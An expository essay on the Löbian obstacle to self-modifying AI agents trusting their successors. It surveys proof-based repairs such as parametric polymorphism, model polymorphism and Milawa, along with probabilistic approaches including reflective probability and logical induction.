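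A designer could still make the chain longer than any agent is likely to need. A starting level of a trillion is easy to write down, and dropping one level from there makes little practical difference. But it is odd that an agent that is supposed to understand itself can never trust a successor's reasoning as fully as its own system would justify, even if the only change is a faster sorting routine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to let a successor keep its parent's full strength, and found some partial solutions.

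### The dispute over whether it matters

Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the obstacle at two MIRI workshops, called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model". In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), she said that a practical AI would need probabilities because it would be uncertain about many things. But she expected it to prove theorems about how its own components would run on ideal hardware, and then estimate the effect of real hardware faults, because it would need enough confidence to last through billions of rewrites. Early on, it would have to judge whether a rewrite would still work as intended once a far more powerful version had spread through the solar system, and it would not yet have the resources to simulate that.

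Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, disagreed with her in a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and that he saw no argument that AIs should be different. Researchers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. An AI could also choose successors that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and explore every move between them, as a model checker does.

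Fallenstein answered that the obstacle affects one specific class of successors that MIRI wanted to use, those that reason by proof, and has nothing to do with the general undecidability of programs. Steinhardt had also suggested accepting any rewrite that comes with a proof of safety, and Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this rule. To believe that the rule is safe, a person has to reason that anything proved safe is safe. An agent that follows the rule can't reason this way about a successor that also follows it.

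She thought Steinhardt's methods suited questions about the details of a program, such as whether a counter will reach zero and end a loop. But nobody can examine the details of the millionth version of an AI, which a much cleverer predecessor will have designed. The designers have to argue that the first version will build only safe successors, which will do the same, and the first version has to be able to use that argument too. This is her best point, because although a finite check of the kind Steinhardt described works for the next version, the version that builds it still needs a general reason to trust its judgement unless it is also limited to finite checks.

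Fallenstein and Steinhardt traced their disagreement to whether some kind of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic, and so not subject to Löb's theorem, would be safe enough for an AI that modifies itself. Steinhardt essentially believed it would. Fallenstein could imagine it but thought it unlikely, and asked how anyone would find such a method. Neither had an example to settle the matter. Another participant objected that an agent could run its proposed successors in simulation. That avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but simulations cannot reproduce some conditions.

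Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the 2013 paper, wrote that no one thinks the world will end because people build AIs that can't handle the Löbian obstacle. He considered the obstacle useful because it was a precise problem that existing theories of reasoning could not solve. None of them could represent an agent that thinks its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality. Yudkowsky defended the unrealistic set-up by comparing it to chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from practical, but he argued that a person who can't describe even that program must be confused about the game. A critic in the discussion of his announcement replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant.

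Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also argued in person, on 27 October 2013. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), shows that Yudkowsky wanted rigour mainly where the system changes itself, rather than proofs everywhere. When Dario Amodei asked whether a vision system trained by statistical methods would already make an AI unsafe, Yudkowsky was happy to include one as long as it made no decisions about policy. "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says," he told Steinhardt, but he did not believe that testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence would work, because conditions would change so much once it became superintelligent.

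Steinhardt replied that guarantees for the Mars rovers also depend on assumptions about how much their surroundings can disturb them, and that space is unusually simple. His point also applies to proofs about AI, because a large change in conditions can make a world model false as easily as it can make a set of tests unrepresentative. Proof has an advantage over testing only for questions that don't depend on the surroundings, such as whether a new version's code contains the same goal as the old version's.

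So far, the critics have correctly predicted how people would build self-modifying systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and avoids the obstacle because it doesn't try to prove that its rewrites are good. But its 80 rounds of rewriting, with a fixed model and a fixed outer program, are not evidence about the billions of unrestricted rounds that Fallenstein considers.

### Reasoners with limited resources

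Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, while a real agent can only read proofs that fit in its memory. One might hope that the obstacle disappears for such an agent. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of the theorem still holds. Let $G(k)$ be a statement about a number *k*, let $f(k)$ be a limit on proof length that grows quickly enough with *k*, and let $\mathrm{Prov}_n$ mean "provable in at most *n* characters". If *T* proves

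$$\mathrm{Prov}_{f(k)}(G(k))\rightarrow G(k)\quad\text{for every }k,$$

then *T* proves $G(k)$ for every sufficiently large *k*.

In the register example, *k* could be the size of the successor's memory and $f(k)$ the longest proof that fits in it. The parent wants one argument that covers successors of every size. If this argument applied to the statement "a successor with memory *k* scores 20 by writing 3 and 5", *T* would prove the statement for every large *k*, although it is false. Critch used the theorem mainly to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate by finding proofs about each other, but it also shows that limiting proof length does not avoid the obstacle.

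With a fixed limit on proof length, the parent can prove that a given claim is true if it has a proof within that limit. For a limit of 100 characters, the parent can check every string of that length or less. If one of them proves the claim, the parent can use that proof. If none does, the conditional holds trivially, because the claim has no proof that short. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, this means checking about 10<sup>170</sup> strings. Much shorter arguments exist, but they also have to get longer as the limit rises, so a parent has to do more work to trust a successor that can read longer proofs.

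## Repairs that let proof-based agents trust successors

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the Löbian obstacle, so a repair has to change either the proof system or what the agent must prove. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a repair.

| Requirement | What it means for the register agent |
|---|---|
| Trust never runs out | Every successor can build another without moving to ever weaker systems |
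| Coherent belief in general statements | If the agent proves that it can prove "step *n* is safe" for every *n*, it also proves "every step is safe" |
| Trust in its own code | If the agent proves that its program will find a proof that 2 and 6 is right, it can write the pair without running the program |
| Equal trust in outside computers | A proof from another machine running the same program counts for as much as a proof from the agent's own chip |

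To trust its own code or outside computers, an agent needs the step from "the system proves this" to "this is true", which Löb's theorem blocks. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, showed that the requirement about general statements, as stated, is impossible too. Each possible proof can be given a number *g*, and for each *g* there is a claim that proof *g* does not prove 0 = 1. The system can prove that it can prove every one of these claims, because either a calculation confirms that proof *g* does not prove 0 = 1, or proof *g* does prove it and the system is inconsistent and proves everything. The requirement would then let the system conclude that no proof proves 0 = 1. This would prove the system's own consistency, which no consistent system of this strength can do. Every repair must therefore weaken some of the requirements.

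### An endless sequence of systems

One way to stop trust from running out is to use an endless sequence of systems, $D_0, D_1, D_2$ and so on. Each consists of Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever the next system proves is true. An agent that uses $D_0$ builds one that uses $D_1$, which builds one that uses $D_2$, and so on. Every agent's system includes at least Peano arithmetic.

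In this simple form, every system in the sequence is inconsistent. Let *H* be the statement that every $D_n$ proves 0 = 1. If *H* is true, $D_1$ proves 0 = 1, and since $D_0$ trusts $D_1$, $D_0$ can prove that *H* implies 0 = 1. The same goes for every other $D_n$. Now suppose Peano arithmetic proved *H*. Every $D_n$ includes Peano arithmetic, so every $D_n$ would prove *H* and therefore 0 = 1, which would make *H* true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves "if *H* is provable, then *H*". By Löb's theorem, it proves *H*, and so every $D_n$ proves 0 = 1.

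Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version adds a guard condition. Let ψ(*n*) mean that proof number *n* does not prove a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The extra axioms of $D_n$ become

$$\psi(n)\rightarrow\big(\mathrm{Prov}_{D_{n+1}}(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi\big)\quad\text{for every statement }\varphi.$$

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(*n*) is true for every *n*, and each $D_n$ can confirm ψ(*n*) by calculation, so in practice every agent can trust its successor. But Peano arithmetic can't prove ψ(*n*) for all *n* at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The argument about *H*, when carried out in Peano arithmetic, therefore has to allow for some *n* at which ψ(*n*) is false. That $D_n$ would have no reason to trust the next system, so the argument no longer shows that it proves 0 = 1.

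The proof that $D_0$ is consistent works backwards from such an exception. Suppose ψ(*n*) is false for some *n*. The extra axioms of $D_n$ are then true because their condition fails, so everything $D_n$ proves is true. The extra axioms of the previous system are therefore also true, since they state that the theorems of $D_n$ are true, and the same reasoning leads back to $D_0$. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, $D_0$ is consistent. If $D_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, $D_0$ is too, and a similar argument covers every later system.

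The drawback is that every $D_n$ proves that some ψ(*n*) is false, meaning that ZFC contains a contradiction. The proof is the argument about *H* with "0 = 1" replaced by "some ψ(*n*) is false". This version works even at an exception, because a system there can prove by calculation that its own ψ(*n*) is false. An agent that uses $D_0$ therefore believes that a long enough search will find a contradiction in ZFC, which is presumably false.

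This error is harmless for proofs that something never happens, where consistency is enough, but it matters for goals that an agent must eventually reach. Suppose the registers must hold 2 and 6 at some point, and each agent may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the job will get done. The first agent reasons that its successor will either write the pair or have a proof in $D_1$ that a later agent will. It trusts $D_1$, so it leaves the job to its successor. The successor reasons the same way about $D_2$, and no agent ever writes the pair. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

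### One system with an unknown number

Benja Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same system. The system $T_\kappa$ adds to Peano arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and for every statement φ the axiom

$$\kappa>0\rightarrow\big(\mathrm{Prov}_{T_\kappa}(\varphi(\kappa))\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\big).$$

If the system proves a statement about κ, the axiom lets it conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Löb's theorem would apply if the conclusion were still about κ. For a statement that doesn't mention κ, such as "3 × 5 = 12", lowering κ changes nothing, but the agent still needs κ > 0 to use the axiom. $T_\kappa$ cannot prove this, because all its axioms are also true when κ is 0.

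The axioms are true for every ordinary value of κ, by induction. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 4. Then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is also true when κ is 4. When κ is 5, the new axioms require only that the system's theorems be true with 4 in place of κ, which they are. The same step leads from 5 to 6, and so on.

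Suppose each agent acts only after proving in $T_\kappa$ that the registers will be safe for the next κ steps. The registers are safe if they hold 0 and 0, or 2 and 6. The parent takes one step, which it checks directly, and hands over to a successor. The successor acts only after proving that the registers will be safe for κ steps after the handover. If κ is above 0, the axiom lets the parent conclude that they will be safe for the first κ − 1 of those steps. Adding its own step gives κ steps. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. The parent therefore meets its standard without predicting the successor's actions, and the successor can use the same argument about its own successor.

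The designers get a stronger guarantee than the agents because they know that "safe for κ steps" is true for every whole number κ, so the registers are safe forever. An agent in the chain can't rule out that κ is 0, and it suspects that successors built after step κ may be unreliable. It builds them anyway because its goal covers only the steps up to κ. But it can never prove that κ is below any particular number, so it can't neglect any step.

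This works only for goals that divide into steps, such as "never hold 3 and 5" or "hold 2 and 6 by step 1,000", but not "hold 2 and 6 eventually". A transfinite version helps by letting κ stand for an ordinal. For every ordinal α below κ, it has an axiom that φ(α) is true if φ(κ) is provable. The induction still works, because if the axioms are true for all ordinals below κ, they are true for κ.

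An agent can then start with a budget of ω and a rule that every delay must lower the budget. It can wait until its first delay to set a deadline, but it must then lower the budget to a finite number, such as 1,000. Each later delay lowers that number, so some agent eventually has to write the pair, which avoids the procrastination paradox. An early attempt to use ordinals failed because its proof lowered κ by one, and no ordinal comes immediately before ω.

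### Model polymorphism in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish outer HOL, the logic the proof assistant uses, from inner HOL, a mathematical description of the same logic that outer HOL can prove theorems about. They wanted to prove theorems in outer HOL of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

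Kumar and others had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar added a program that takes a statement, constructs a model in which the inner version means the same as the outer version, and proves that the two match. So if inner HOL proves the statement, the inner version is true in that model, and therefore the outer version is true. The method assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which outer HOL can't prove. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the earlier work had assumed a model of set theory, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar derive one from a simpler axiom.

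The proof in inner HOL cannot use the assumption about the cardinal, so the method works only once. With two such cardinals, outer HOL can trust inner proofs that assume one, and in general it needs *n* + 1 to trust proofs that assume *n*. To keep this requirement from leading back to the chain of ever weaker systems, Fallenstein and Kumar link the number of cardinals to the number of updates.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that approves replacements. Let $C(t)$ mean that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, one above another. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version *v*, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it has a proof of

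$$C(t)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can conclude only

$$C(t+1)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\quad\text{for every }t,$$

which needs one more cardinal. But the old version has to be safe for *t* + 1 updates if *v* is to be safe for *t*, because installing *v* is itself an update. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel out, so the old version meets the same condition it imposes on *v*. The proof about *v* can use the same argument about the versions that follow.

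The designers still have to assume $C(t)$ for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC plus a Mahlo cardinal is more than enough to construct a model in which this holds. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists study Mahlo cardinals, but assuming that one exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal.

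The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It produces the required theorem for a given statement, which HOL4 then checks. Fallenstein and Kumar used the operating system only as an illustration and left a real self-modifying system for future work.

### Milawa

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a working program, Milawa, that replaces its own proof checker. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out. Such proofs can be enormous, and a lemma that any member of a list is smaller than the list takes 4.7 million pairs of data. Milawa therefore installs ten more powerful checkers, one after another. One adds shortcuts for basic logic, a later one allows whole rewriting procedures as single steps, and the last accepts the high-level commands that people use to find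 proofs.

Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the user has to prove a "fidelity claim", and the current checker has to accept the proof. In outline, the claim is

$$\text{new checker accepts }\varphi\ \rightarrow\ \text{the original checker accepts some full proof of }\varphi.$$

A more powerful checker accepts shorter proofs but no new theorems. Each new checker is compared with the original, so small departures can't add up over a series of switches.

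The fidelity claim is only that if one program accepts a formula, another would accept it too, given a longer proof. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the claim does not include the further assertion that provable formulas are true. The parent in the register example also had to prove that its successor's conclusions were true.

Davis and Myreen used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that the machine code running the kernel executes it correctly. They combined these results into a theorem that Milawa proves only true statements, however anyone uses the switching command. Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof either, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. The verified machine code is 8,200 lines long and relies on 200 lines of unverified C to set up its memory. The theorem also assumes that the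 processor matches its formal model.

An agent could replace its checker in this way any number of times if its rule were "never act on a claim that the original system could not prove". The designers would supply the belief that the original system is sound, and the agent would never have to prove it. Like Schmidhuber's relaxed condition for rewrites, this rule compares the new version with the old. But the agent couldn't adopt a new axiom that the original system can't prove, such as one about new hardware. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest using their method to require a new checker to be sound, whether or not the old one could prove the same things. That would allow stronger logics but require the assumptions about large cardinals.

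### Changing the logic

Weaver keeps the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. His rules allow inferring "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but not the reverse. They also don't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

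His agents follow the rule that if *A* permits an action, so does "*A* is assertible". Suppose another computer that uses the same system reports that it has proved that 2 and 6 is the right pair. The agent can infer that this claim is assertible and write the pair without reading the proof. The rule also covers general statements. If the agent proves that every case of a general statement is provable, it can infer that every case is assertible, and therefore that the general statement is assertible.

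A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because the parent has to endorse all its future judgements at once. Weaver gives the *i*th agent a constant $\kappa_i$. The agent may act once it has proved that its action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible $\kappa_i$ times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on. He sets

$$\kappa_i=\kappa_{i+1}+1,$$

so each successor has a slightly stricter standard than its parent, and the parent can approve it. But no endless sequence of ordinary whole numbers falls by one each time, so the constants can't all stand for ordinary numbers. The equations are still consistent, because any finite set of them has a solution in ordinary numbers. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified, very large number. He assumes without proof that his results about soundness carry over to the system with these constants,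 and admits that the solution is non-standard. A simpler option he mentions is to let the second agent look for proofs but not act.

Fact C in the proof of Löb's theorem has a counterpart for belief, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief with this principle become contradictory if agents can think about self-referential sentences. His two "Löb-safe" logics drop the principle but keep the rules that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent.

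An agent that reasons by proof can't use this repair, because the principle it would have to drop, that a system can verify its own proofs, is a theorem of arithmetic. Ahrenbach's logics also become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, as he says they should. One example is the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence." If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states, so we have proved the sentence. But the logics include the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know it.

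This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. It uses the rule that whatever the agent knows is true, which corresponds to the step from "assertible" to "true" that Weaver gives up, but not the principle that Ahrenbach dropped. Ahrenbach also has no theorem about successors, so the table below omits his logics.

| Repair | Trust never runs out | General statements | Its own code | Outside computers |
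|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless sequence | Yes | If a later system proves every case | No | If they use a later system |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that divide into steps | With κ lowered by one | With κ lowered by one | With κ lowered by one |
| Model polymorphism | Yes, given enough large cardinals | For proofs that assume one cardinal fewer | For proofs that assume one cardinal fewer | For proofs that assume one cardinal fewer |
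| Milawa | Yes, for checkers that prove nothing new | No | Yes, once it has a proof of fidelity | Outside its scope |
| Weaver's assertibility | Yes, with non-standard constants | For permission to act | For permission to act | For permission to act |

Parametric polymorphism seems the best of the five for an agent whose goal is to avoid some disaster, because its agents keep the same formal system and its axioms are true for every ordinary value of κ. Milawa's method is more limited, but only it runs as a real self-modifying program.

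### Approximate trust for a limited time

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that gives up exact trust. It starts from Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain its own code. The program simulates that code for at most *T* steps, so that the simulation always ends, then evaluates the result and modifies itself accordingly. Like other uses of simulation, this avoids the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues likewise conclude that only restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can close the gap they found in gates for self-improvement.

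This gives up any assurance about what happens after step *T*. Unlike the κ in Fallenstein's "safe for κ steps", *T* is a definite number. If *T* is 1,000, a successor that waits 1,000 steps and then writes 3 and 5 passes the test. An agent using parametric polymorphism would reject this successor, because it would have to prove safety without knowing whether κ is above 1,000.

Repeating the test for each new version doesn't solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for every bounded check that is fixed in advance and never rejects correct behaviour, there is a series of programs that passes at every stage while violating the requirement throughout. Each check covers only a finite part of a program's behaviour, so the violation can always lie outside that part.

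Simulation also brings back the problem of trust that runs out after a finite number of generations. Suppose the successor begins by simulating its own successor for *T* steps, and that simulating a step takes at least one step. A parent that simulates the successor for *T* steps then sees only that simulation, not the decision that follows, so the parent needs a longer limit than its successor. The limits therefore have to shrink with each generation, and an agent that starts with a limit of 1,000 steps can have at most 1,000 generations of successors.

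## Self-trust with probabilities instead of proofs

Parametric polymorphism and the other repairs keep the rule that an agent acts only on what it has proved, but no physical machine can follow this rule perfectly. In the discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a commenter pointed out that a real theorem prover always has some small chance of error, and suspected that allowing for it would ruin both the Löbian argument and the proposed solution. Another agreed that a real reasoner would need probabilities, but said that nobody yet really understood how to assign them to logical statements.

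Probabilities might help because they require a weaker kind of trust. The parent in the register example had to prove that whatever its successor proves about a pair is true. With probabilities, it could instead trust that if the successor is 99 per cent sure of a pair, the pair is about 99 per cent likely to be right.

### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong checked whether the proof of Löb's theorem still works with probabilities. Here $\mathrm{Bel}_a(X)$ means that the system gives *X* a probability of at least 1 − *a*. The three facts about provability then change as follows.

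| Fact | With proof | With probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | If *T* proves *X*, it proves Prov(*X*) | If the system proves *X*, it proves $\mathrm{Bel}_a(X)$ for any *a* > 0 |
| B | Prov(*X* → *Y*) and Prov(*X*) imply Prov(*Y*) | $\mathrm{Bel}_a(X\to Y)$ and $\mathrm{Bel}_b(X)$ imply $\mathrm{Bel}_{a+b}(Y)$ |
| C | Prov(*X*) implies Prov(Prov(*X*)) | $\mathrm{Bel}_a(X)$ implies $\mathrm{Bel}_c(\mathrm{Bel}_{a+b}(X))$ for any *b*, *c* > 0 |

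Fact C needs the extra margin *b* because the system knows its own probabilities only approximately. If it gives *X* a probability of exactly 95 per cent, it can be almost certain that that probability is above 94.9 per cent, but not that it is at least 95 per cent.

This small margin stops the proof. Let *L* be the sentence "If the system gives this sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent, then *G*", and suppose the system can prove that *G* is true if *G* has a probability of at least 94 per cent. The first seven lines of the original proof then lead to "If *L* has a probability of at least 96 per cent, then *G*". In the original, line 7 was exactly what *L* states, so *L* was a theorem and *G* followed. Here the threshold in *L* is 95 per cent, not 96, so the last three lines do not follow. A smaller margin brings the two thresholds closer together but never makes them equal.

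Armstrong also gave a counterexample to a probabilistic Löb's theorem, since the failure of one proof does not make the theorem false. Let *G* be "3 × 5 = 12". The system can refute *G*, so it can prove that the negation of *G* has probability at least 99 per cent. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, it can prove that *G* has probability at most 1 per cent. It can therefore prove "if *G* has probability at least 95 per cent, then *G*", because the condition is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then give it a proof of *G*. A parent that relies on proof can also refute *G*, but it cannot prove that its system will never prove *G*.

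*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* summarizes the result as showing no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) agree that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. Their summary is more accurate. Armstrong was more optimistic at the time, and told a reader that the problem was nearly solved because agents could trust future copies of themselves without using weaker systems. But he also said that this would require a probability function that someone had defined and could compute. His counterexample concerns a claim that the system can already refute, whereas a parent needs to trust its successor about claims that the parent cannot settle.

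### A probability function that describes itself

Armstrong was working with a theory by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the theory as a loophole in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors proved that a language can nevertheless contain its own probability function.

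They start from a coherent function *P*, which means that *P*(φ) is the proportion of models in which φ is true, under some weighting of the models. They then add a symbol for *P* to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. The reflection principle connects the function with the symbol. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Rightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1,$$

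where the corner marks show that *P* is the symbol inside the language. If a sentence has a probability of 0.7, the system is certain that the probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but the principle never makes it certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

The strict inequalities avoid the liar paradox. Let *G* be "The probability of *G* is less than 0.5". If *P*(*G*) were 0.4, the system would be certain that the probability is below 0.5, and therefore certain of *G*, so *P*(*G*) would be 1. If *P*(*G*) were 0.6, the system would be certain that *G* is false, so *P*(*G*) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. With ≤ instead of <, the system would be certain that the probability is exactly 0.5, which makes *G* false, so *P*(*G*) would be 0. With <, the system can't distinguish a probability of exactly 0.5 from one very slightly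 less, and it gives *G* a probability of 0.5.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such a function exists. Each coherent function *P*′ that gives every theorem a probability of 1 has a list of statements that are true of it, of the form "the probability of φ lies between *a* and *b*". Let *f*(*P*′) be the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on this list. The set is never empty, because the original theory has no axioms about the new symbol and so cannot contradict any description of it. Since the space of coherent functions is compact and convex and *f* behaves well enough at limits, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some *P* belongs to *f*(*P*), which means that *P* assigns probability 1 to an accurate description of itself.

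The theorem gives no way to find *P*, and no program could even approximate it. If a program could calculate every probability to within 0.1, someone could use it to write a program *M* that estimates the probability of "*M* outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If *M* outputs 1, the theory can prove this by following the calculation, so the sentence has probability 1 and *M* should have output 0. If *M* outputs 0, the sentence has probability 0 and *M* should have output 1.

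Although every instance of the reflection principle holds, *P* also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that they all do, because this leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that *P* cannot even assign positive probability to the combined claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside the language. As with proof, trust is possible in particular cases but not in general. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the Löbian obstacle remains until someone supplies a computable version of this approach and shows how a self-modifying agent would use it.

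### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a method that a computer can, in principle, run to assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign such probabilities.

The method treats each sentence as a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the probability the system gives the sentence that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75 per cent. A slow theorem prover keeps adding theorems to a public list. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders to buy or sell.

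Suppose "2 × 6 = 12" still costs 50 cents every day after the prover has published a proof. A trader that buys one share a day then gains 50 cents a day without limit, having risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying both for 90 cents guarantees a dollar.

A trader's cash and shares can be valued under each way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit if the trader's orders can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

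Self-reference could make such prices impossible. Take the sentence "On day *n* this sentence costs less than 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Each day, their algorithm combines many traders into one, limits their budgets, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which keeps its total gain over all days to at most one dollar. The price of these sentences approaches 50 cents as *n* grows.

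A logical inductor can be confident about a calculation long before anyone could finish it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers every input and each run takes far longer than the last. Once a logical inductor has learned the pattern, it assigns a probability close to 1, by day *n*, to the claim that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2. An agent needs this kind of confidence about a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

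Gödel's theorem still applies. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic eventually assigns a high probability to there being no proof of a contradiction within a billion symbols, or within any other length it can compute. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent never approaches 1.

### Deferring to a later opinion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor gives a claim today is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to give it on a later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this property does not guarantee that an agent trusts its later self. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects its later probability to be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The average is 0.5, as required. But the agent might also think that the claim is false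 if the later probability is 0.9 and true if it is 0.1. It should then do the opposite of whatever its later self recommends.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence in question on day *n*, $f(n)$ a later day, $p_n$ a probability and $\mathbb{E}_n$ the inductor's expectation on day *n*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\big]\ \gtrsim_n\ p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\big].$$

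Here $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The function Ind is 1 when the later price is clearly above $p_n$, 0 when it is not above it, and in between across a narrow band of width $\delta_n$. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ allows the left side to fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Dividing by the expectation on the right gives the rough meaning:

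$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p)\ \gtrsim\ p.$$

The narrow band serves the same purpose as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle. With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would be false. For example, if φ is "My later price will be below 0.5", then φ is certainly false whenever the later price is 0.5 or more, so an agent should not defer to that price.

Suppose the register agent faces a harder target and thinks a certain pair is 60 per cent likely to meet it. A correct pair still scores 20 and a wrong one −1,000, so writing it now has an expected utility of

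$$0.6\times 20-0.4\times 1000=-388.$$

The agent could instead let its later self write the pair only if the later probability is above 0.99. Say it sees a 50 per cent chance of that. Self-trust tells it that the pair is then at least 99 per cent likely to be right, so deferring has an expected utility of at least

$$0.5\times(0.99\times 20-0.01\times 1000)=4.9.$$

Deferring beats both writing now and doing nothing, even if the agent does not know how its later self will reach its opinion. However, if the left side of the theorem falls short by ε on that day, the guaranteed value is only 4.9 − 1,020ε, which is negative once ε exceeds about 0.005. The theorem also covers only later prices of the same logical inductor, so it can justify handing over to a successor that continues the calculation, but not to one that has invented a new way of reasoning.

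### Keeping control of one's own choices

An agent might trust its later beliefs and still want to change how it turns beliefs into actions. Sam Eisenstat found conditions under which an agent built on a logical inductor would have no reason to let another program choose its actions.

In his argument, the agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, and a known, computable formula assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of choices. The early choices settle most of the utility, so he rescales the formula each turn to keep the present choice from becoming negligible. The agent picks whichever option has the higher expected rescaled utility. Let *B* be any program that can list its own choices efficiently, and let *k* be a fixed number. Under a further assumption about the agent's estimates, the expected gain from letting *B* make the next *k* choices tends to zero or below as the turns go by.

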